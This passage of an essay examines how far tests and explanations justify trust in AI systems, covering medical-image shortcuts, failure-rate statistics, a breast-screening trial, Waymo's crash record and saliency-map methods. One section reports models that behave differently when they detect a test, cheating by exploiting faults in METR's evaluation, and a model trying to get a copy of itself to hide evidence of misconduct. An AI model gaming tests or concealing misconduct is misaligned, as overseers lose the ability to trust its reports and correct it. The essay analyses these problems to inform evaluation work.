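General-purpose models that accept both text and images have a different weakness, in that they may not need the image to answer correctly. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice medical questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, with and without the accompanying images. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9 per cent with the images and 67.6 per cent without them on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, and 86.6 and 82.9 per cent on the *JAMA* questions.

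Answering without the image could be harmless if the patient's history gives the answer, as it may for a doctor. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3 per cent of these correctly with the image and 37.7 per cent without it, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without the image fell to 20 per cent. Evidently, either the original options had contained clues to the answer or the model's training data had included the questions.

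GPT-5 did use the images, since it scored 66.3 per cent with them and 37.7 per cent without. But when Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 further cases with ones that made a different option correct, its accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. The older GPT-4o usually declined to answer the 175 questions without their images. A user would want that response, but it gave GPT-4o the lowest score, 3.4 per cent.

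*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that for every combination of model and test it tried, accuracy without the images was greater than the extra accuracy the images provided. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the score without images includes lucky guesses. The paper's other main result is stronger evidence. A fairly small language model, trained only on questions and answers with the images removed, outperformed the leading models and human radiologists on held-out questions about chest X-rays. Because this model could not see the X-rays, the test must have rewarded something other than the ability to read them.

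The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models on 124 misleading patterns in everyday pictures and found that even the best models frequently relied on them. Extra training on artificial examples helped the models with unfamiliar patterns but lowered their overall performance. Newer models have appeared since these studies. Gu and colleagues found modest improvement from one generation to the next, so their results do not suggest that the weakness is permanent.

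### The reply that better tests would catch these failures

A defender of testing can point out that researchers found nearly all of these failures by testing. Zech and colleagues tested their network on data from Indiana, and Gu and colleagues ran their tests with the images removed. On this view, the remedy is to run the right tests before anyone relies on the system.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend much the same. They describe three kinds of stress tests, which check a model for particular weaknesses. Testers can score groups of cases separately, such as patients with different skin types. They can use cases that differ from the training data in a known way, such as pictures from a new camera. Or they can change one detail of a case and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Any of these tests would have exposed the flaw in the network that reads the hospital's mark. Scoring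 unmarked scans separately, for example, would have shown that it missed all 25 ill patients in that group.

Testers can also examine the data before they train anything. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness between the scans of infected and uninfected patients. These networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets assembled by medical professionals, including BIMCV from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also took COVID-19 scans from a BIMCV collection and added uninfected patients from another Spanish source, and the networks they trained on the combined data failed elsewhere. A dataset that passes the checks for sharpness and contrast may therefore still contain other shortcuts,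 and combining it with scans from another source can add new ones.

Medical researchers have begun to plan such checks. A 2025 protocol for testing an AI system on prostate biopsies, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, identifies in advance the scanner as a possible shortcut and sets out steps to deal with it. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a review of lung cancer systems, calls for tests at other places and later dates, separate results for each scanner and laboratory, and stress tests that imitate plausible changes in how hospitals make images.

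The reply is convincing for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, but less so for a shortcut that works in every hospital. Zech and colleagues describe a network for detecting a collapsed lung, which may learn to look for the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such tubes are common in hospitals everywhere, so the network could do well at one site after another but might miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. D'Amour and colleagues cite a similar case, a skin cancer network that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious moles. As with the asthma rule, the records reflect what doctors had already decided or done.

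A test could catch these faults if it used only patients whom no doctor had yet treated or marked. But somebody must first realise that treatment matters, and DeGrave and colleagues got some of their suspicions from saliency maps rather than tests. A trial in real emergency departments could reveal the missed patients even if nobody suspected the tube, but those patients would suffer some harm.

### Systems that respond to being tested

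All these tests assume that a system treats a case the same way whether or not it is part of a test. That assumption is safe for a scan classifier, which has no information about why it was given a scan. A language model receives much more context, and some models pick up signs that they are being evaluated. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI. They report that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. "Awareness" here need not imply any experience, only that the model detects signs of a test and acts differently because of them.

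Testers can expose a shortcut by finding cases that lack the misleading feature. When the feature is a sign of being tested, every test the model can recognise contains it. Suppose a model never breaks its instructions when it detects a sign of a test, but breaks them in one task out of 100 when it detects none. Recognisable tests would record no violations, however many testers ran. Running more of them would measure the model's conduct under test more precisely but provide no information about its conduct in use.

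Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can come to respond to signs of a test without anybody intending it. Its testers can also make their tests more realistic or monitor the model in use, but they may not know which signs it responds to, and a more capable model may detect subtler ones.

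Models can also distort a test by getting round its rules. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up (METR, 2026).

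| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR still judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

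Cheating of this kind is partly an ordinary shortcut, because the model gets a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Testers who notice it can fix the test. It is harder to interpret because METR also observed substantial reasoning by the model about its evaluation environment. If such a model later shows fewer problems, it may have improved, or it may have become better at recognising when it is being tested.

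### What becomes of the comparison with drugs

LeCun's comparison of models to drugs works fairly well for scan classifiers. A network that relied on one hospital's mark is like a drug tested on too narrow a group of patients, and both need a broader trial. A drug also cannot detect that it is in a trial. People may behave differently because they are in a trial, for instance by taking their pills more regularly, but the drug's chemistry does not change.

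London's case for trusting trials depends on doctors being able to apply the results to similar patients. A model that responds to signs of a test may treat the same request differently when those signs are absent, so its test results may not apply even to similar cases. Researchers who run drug trials often keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting, but testers of such a model would have to keep the model itself from detecting the test.

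Regulators also watch for side effects after a drug goes on sale, and AI companies can monitor their models in a similar way, although a model, unlike a drug, could learn to hide bad behaviour. METR says OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models inside the company brought several incidents to light. It found this reassuring, because a company that catches fairly open misconduct would probably also catch something worse. But in some of the incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less bad behaviour, since they may have learned to evade detection.

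## How much testing a given degree of trust requires

Testers of a scan classifier don't have to worry that it will behave better when observed, but they still have to decide how many cases to test. A short calculation shows how much they can conclude from a run of successes.

### What a run without failures proves

Let p be the chance that a system fails on any one case. If the cases are independent, it succeeds on all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no failures can work out how high p would have to be for such a run to be surprising. By convention they draw the line at a probability of 5 per cent:

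(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 runs of 3,000 trials would have no failures.

This bound applies to the whole mixture of cases. If one case in 100 involves a particular risk, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, the 3,000 trials include only about 30 such cases, and the bound for them is much weaker.

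| Trials, all successful | Bound on the overall failure rate | Risky cases among them | Bound for the risky kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300 | 1% |

A system that fails on one in 20 risky cases has about a one in five chance of passing all 30 (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). If it never fails on other cases, its overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, well within the bound.

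Testers who know which cases are risky can learn far more from the same number of trials. If they use 1,000 of the 3,000 trials on risky cases and see no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for those cases falls from about 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The bound for the other cases rises only from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent. Testers who haven't thought of the risky cases can't divide their trials this way, and may not know that only 30 of their trials covered such cases.

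The calculation also depends on assumptions that often fail. The trials must be independent, but 3,000 scans from 300 patients are not, because a network that reads a patient's first scan correctly will probably read the next nine correctly too. The system must stay the same, so strictly speaking a software update sets n back to zero. The mix of cases must also match the mix in use, an assumption that fails for a network that relies on one hospital's mark and for a language model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

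### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

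Even that would show only that the cars were probably no worse than people. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20 per cent improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths at the benchmark rate, and cars 20 per cent safer would have about 44. A count of 44 typically varies by six or seven in either direction by chance, so a gap of 11 is only just convincing. The paper describes RAND's method as inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes another for records with up to ten fatal crashes. A better formula may change the required distance, but it can't make a short record informative. According to Automotive Fleet, Paddock told reporters that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Human drivers would have about a 90 per cent chance of covering that distance without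 a death.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

Engineers who build flight controls had faced a harder version of this problem, because the usual target for an airliner's most critical functions is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single test rig. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that nobody could measure failure rates this low by testing software as a black box.

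They also rejected the idea of avoiding the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that the failures are independent would take about as much testing as the voting was meant to avoid.

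Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Consider someone who initially regards every failure rate as equally plausible, and then sees a system run for t hours without failing. For this person, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t ÷ (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion.

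*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a researcher who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that give some confidence in it before it is driven. The researchers therefore studied how much that confidence grows with driving. They found that strong claims were still hard to prove, and that the result depended heavily on how confident people could be beforehand.

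How much trust a test justifies depends partly on how likely a flaw seemed beforehand. Suppose a system fails either once in a million cases or, if it is flawed, once in 1,000. After 3,000 trials without a failure, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance of a flaw at about 5 per cent. Someone who was initially 90 per cent sure of a flaw should still put it at about 31 per cent.

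People who trust airliners therefore rely on more than hours flown. Engineers can also examine the design of the flight software, the rules it follows and the physics of the aircraft. They can get less evidence of this kind from an opaque network. This shortage of evidence is the weakest point in the case for relying on tests, but it matters only when the tolerable failure rate is too low to measure.

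### A randomised trial in breast screening

Breast screening does not have this problem, because radiologists miss enough cancers for researchers to count. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or to screening supported by AI, and excluded 19 from the analysis (HealthDay, 2026). In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a neural network called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

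*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in the *Lancet*. Its main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers found after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. Unlike a count of detected cancers, a count of interval cancers shows what the screening may have missed.

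| | With AI | Ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5 per cent. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared. The AI group's higher sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031, according to Epocrates). The radiologists had 44 per cent less to read, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

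The size of the trial mattered. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 at an interim stage of the trial, with 80,033 women. The difference was just short of statistical significance, so the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined.

The final difference in interval cancers could still be due to chance. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI-supported group and 93 in the ordinary screening group. By a rough calculation, those counts are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers with AI support to nearly a fifth more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not unacceptably worse than ordinary screening, and it did show that, but it did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

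Finding more cancers also doesn't necessarily mean saving more lives. For every 1,000 women, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the extra detection is a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, the published outcomes do not include deaths.

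MASAI is nevertheless strong evidence that tests can justify trust. It measured what happened to women when radiologists used the network. Public bodies and a cancer charity paid for it, according to Lund University. Nobody had to explain how the network produced its scores. However, the marks on suspicious areas showed radiologists where to look. Because every radiologist in the AI group had these marks, the trial can't show how much they contributed.

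At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the results support using Transpara alongside radiologists, but not on its own. In comments published by AJMC, Gommers herself presents the results as a reason to use AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

The trial also tested only version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. For interval cancers the figures were practically the same, at 44.5 and 45.0 per cent. The update therefore seems to be an improvement, but it changes which women get a second reader, and no comparison of this kind has shown how that affects their health.

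Using AI screening in another country raises the same difficulty. The European panel cites studies elsewhere that found 17 or 18 per cent more cancers with AI, compared with 29 per cent in MASAI. These studies make it less likely that the benefit is limited to Sweden. But they were not randomised, and screening programmes differ in how they divide the work between radiologists and software.

### Waymo's crash record

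The evidence about Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, comes from comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers, because nobody has randomly assigned people to taxis with and without drivers. The most recent peer-reviewed study, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, examines whether time of day and day of week matter in this comparison. It covers 127 million miles up to September 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

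Crashes are much more common at night, when Waymo's taxis do an unusually large share of their driving. The researchers therefore calculated how often human drivers would have crashed if they had driven in the same places, at the same hours and on the same days of the week. People driving on Waymo's schedule would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate, depending on the type of crash. Against that benchmark, Waymo's rates were far lower:

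| Crashes involving | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| An airbag going off | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) estimates that Waymo had 359 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, regardless of fault. This implies about 80 crashes for Waymo and about 440 for human drivers. A difference that large is very unlikely to be luck.

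Bias is a more serious concern, since the researchers work for Waymo and had to make many choices about which crashes and miles to compare. Reviewers for *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the paper, and the crash data come from reports that companies must file with the federal government. In an independent analysis of the federal reports, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, removed duplicates and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's overall crash rate over about 50 million miles was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

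In the independent study, the results varied more between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven. The human drivers in both comparisons include drunk and sleepy ones, so the comparisons don't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person.

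Deaths remain the hardest outcome to measure. Waymo says fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison. According to its safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies, and one death raises the requirement to about 435 million. The benchmark also depends on the city. On surface streets (all roads except freeways), human drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. A national average overstates the risk in Boston threefold, so a fleet there would need about three times as many miles without a death to show that it was as safe as local drivers.

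As in MASAI, nobody needed to explain the software to obtain these results, but here humans supervised it much less. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) defines rider-only driving as driving without a human driver, either in the car or remote. People still decide where and in what weather the cars may operate, and remote staff can advise a car that is stuck. The crash record is therefore evidence about the software within those limits.

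### Closed freeways, school buses and monitoring after deployment

Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after the period Scanlon and colleagues studied. It paused them in May 2026 because cars had driven onto sections closed for construction, and began restoring them at the end of July, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports. In November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes three cars entering a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame after Waymo had taken corrective action. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo's good record over 127 million miles on city streets had provided little information about how its cars would handle closed sections of freeway.

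Unusual situations on ordinary roads also caused problems. In spring 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 taxis because their software might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. The recall followed an incident in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Waymo restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a full fix.

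School buses are a better test of whether an update works. American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past. The company said it had finished updating the software in November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that federal regulators opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update was adequate, because most of the violations had happened after it. The school district in Austin alone had documented 19 violations.

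These failures can occur alongside an excellent crash record. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the violation doesn't appear in the crash figures. Encounters with stopped school buses also make up a tiny share of the miles driven, which makes them a real-life version of the 30 risky cases among 3,000.

They also show what monitoring after deployment can add. In May 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week. At that rate, a failure that happens once in a million trips will turn up about every two weeks, whereas testers would need three million trips without a failure to rule it out in advance. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* makes a related argument for deploying the cars before they are perfect, because cars in widespread use would cover more miles and improve faster. The drawback is that passengers,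 pedestrians and schoolchildren bear the risk while the company collects the evidence.

Monitoring also requires good records. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS says it is impossible to know how common crashes are for the other companies. Its researchers had to read and classify the reports themselves, and judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes were serious enough that a person would have reported them to the police. IIHS does not think the reporting system is good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. California has since adopted rules with broader data reporting, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

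Each software update to a car makes its earlier record less conclusive. LeCun's comparison between drugs and models is weakest here, because a drug keeps its formula after approval. An update rarely changes everything, so it would be unreasonable to ignore the previous 127 million miles. But engineers most need to retest whatever they changed, because the old record is weakest as evidence about that.

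Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. How much that shows depends on how many stopped buses its cars have met since then, and whether anyone checked that the cars stopped. If observers confirmed that the cars stopped for all of 300 buses, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 100 by the 3/n rule. If the cars met only 30, they could still be failing to stop for as many as 1 in 10.

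## Whether explanations reveal the failures that tests miss

People who watch Waymo's cars encounter 300 stopped school buses can estimate how often the cars fail to stop, but they can't tell what in the scene the software responds to. Supporters of explanations hope to learn that from the model itself, and so find faults before anyone has thought of testing for them. Explanations led DeGrave and colleagues to some of their suspicions about COVID-19 networks. To find out whether explanations reliably reveal faults, researchers have deliberately built faulty models and checked whether people who see the explanations notice the faults.

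### How LIME explains one prediction

One of the best-known methods is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier. It needs only the model's outputs. To explain why a network classified a photograph as a wolf, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
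2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the probability it gives to "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible, using only a few patches.

The fit minimises the total, over all the copies, of

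closeness × (network's output − simple model's output)²

Suppose a photograph has only two patches, the snow and the animal, and the network gives these invented outputs:

| Snow | Animal | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 |
| Visible | Greyed out | 0.85 |
| Greyed out | Visible | 0.20 |
| Greyed out | Greyed out | 0.15 |

A sum that starts at 0.15 and adds 0.70 for the snow and 0.05 for the animal reproduces all four outputs, so the explanation highlights the snow. Such a sum seldom fits a real network exactly, because the effect of one patch depends on the others, so LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. An explanation that is true of this photograph may not hold for the next.

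To check whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to readable models that used at most ten features for any case. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. Rudin's objection that an imitation can give the wrong reasons still applies, though LIME's imitation has to be right only near one case. LIME is also limited by its use of image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of patches can explain why a network labels sepia photographs "retro".

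### Huskies in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues then deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model labeled a picture "wolf" whenever it had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the model and how they thought it worked, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

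| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. The two mistakes were also strong clues, and nearly half the students had thought of the snow before seeing the explanations. Anyone who suspected the snow could have tested the model on more huskies in snow.

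A text classifier provides better evidence. It sorted internet posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and got 94 per cent of held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words from the posts' headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples. Of those examples, 99 per cent were about atheism. When the researchers removed many such words and retrained the classifier, its score on held-out posts fell to 88.6 per cent, but its score on web pages about the two subjects rose from 57.3 to 69.0 per cent.

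Someone who relied on the held-out scores would have chosen the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. When shown explanations of both classifiers, most chose the better one. In another experiment, similar recruits marked words they thought the classifier should ignore. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the recruits had never seen. But the researchers knew which classifier was better only because they had tested both on the web pages. The explanations were a better guide than a poor test, and would have been most valuable to someone who had no web pages to test on.

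### How a saliency map is computed

LIME treats the model as a black box, whereas most saliency maps use its weights. The simplest kind, a gradient map, highlights the pixels that would change the output most if each were made slightly brighter. The calculation is like the one in gradient descent, but for pixels instead of weights.

In the four-pixel network described earlier, extra brightness in the second pixel changes the output at a rate of −3.0 through neuron A and −0.75 through neuron B, a total of −3.75. For the picture that the network classified as a cat, the full calculation gives:

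| Pixel | Brightness | Slope | Slope × brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −3.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

A map of the slopes highlights the second pixel most. Another common method multiplies each slope by the pixel's brightness, and a map of those products highlights the first pixel most. Both maps are correct. Each slope describes the effect of a small change in a pixel's brightness, while the products divide the network's output of 1.0 among the pixels.

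Sebastian Bordt, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2025) that an explanation is a statistic of a complicated function, much as an average is a statistic of a data set. An average income is useful to someone who knows what it measures but misleading to someone who takes it for the typical income. The researchers also complain that papers on explanation methods barely discuss how the numbers relate to the questions people have. A doctor who wants to know whether a hospital's mark changed a diagnosis, for example, can't tell from a highlighted patch whether the map measures that.

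### A photographer's tag on the horses

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading the faces of the people who asked, and that he failed when he couldn't see them. Researchers now use his name for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found one that recognised horses. They compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both were very accurate. They then made maps using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers to give each pixel a score. The scores add up to the output, as the products do in the table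 above. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

The photographs came from the website Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright mark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and entrants of the contest that used the collection did not notice this for many years. The test photographs had the marks too, so the held-out score did not show that the classifier relied on them, but a heatmap of a single marked horse photograph could.

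The maps suggested that the older classifier was relying on the tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by testing altered photographs. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older classifier became much less confident, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

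They also found a shortcut they had not suspected. Reading thousands of maps one at a time is slow, so they had a computer group the maps by similarity. For aeroplanes, the groups suggested that the neural network was using the borders of the picture. Software had padded the photographs to make them square, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this when reading the maps by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network was using it. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal unknown failures, although the researchers needed a computer to sort the maps and still had to work out for themselves what one group had in common.

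### Maps that survive scrambling the network

People may find a saliency map convincing because it highlights the object they would have looked at themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all.

In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing it had learned remained. A faithful map should change greatly. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network to memorise them. It matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the real labels.

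Plain gradient maps passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, failed. After the researchers randomised all the weights of a network that had recognised a bird, guided backpropagation still produced a map showing the bird. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

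Maps based on slope times brightness were harder to judge. Scrambling the network changed the sign of many pixels' scores, but the outline of the bird was still visible because much of the shape came from the brightness of the picture itself. A person looking at such a map might not realise that the network had learned nothing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the design of the checks. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The paper used pictures with two objects and trained networks to label each picture by only one of them. Guided backpropagation also passed these checks, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. The paper concluded that the checks may be too weak to show which method is better. The original result still rules out trusting a map just because it looks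 sensible, but a method that failed the original checks may still be useful for some tasks.

### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

Someone who suspects a shortcut can choose the right pictures to explain, but anyone else has to come across one of those pictures and recognise the problem. If a tag appears on a fifth of horse photographs, a person who reads ten maps chosen at random has about an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one tagged picture (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it appears on one photograph in 100, the chance is below 10 per cent. Explanations therefore have the same difficulty with rare cases as tests do, even when every map is faithful.

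Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a visual cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of training pictures. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if every cue did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

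Saliency maps of the flawed models highlighted the tag on tagged X-rays but gave no clear sign of a problem on untagged ones. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

The maps also raised false alarms, highlighting the tag on X-rays even when the model ignored it. The researchers scored each map by its resemblance to one that showed only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. On the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation did best of the four methods tested on flawed models, scoring 0.81, but worst on sound ones, where a lower score is better, scoring 0.61. A method that tends to trace any sharp-edged object would produce this pattern. Even a map that seems to confirm a suspicion therefore needs a check like cutting out the horse tag.

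The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model themselves. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. They saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, or scores for how much the model relied on concepts that someone had named in advance. The median ratings were:

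| Explanation shown | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
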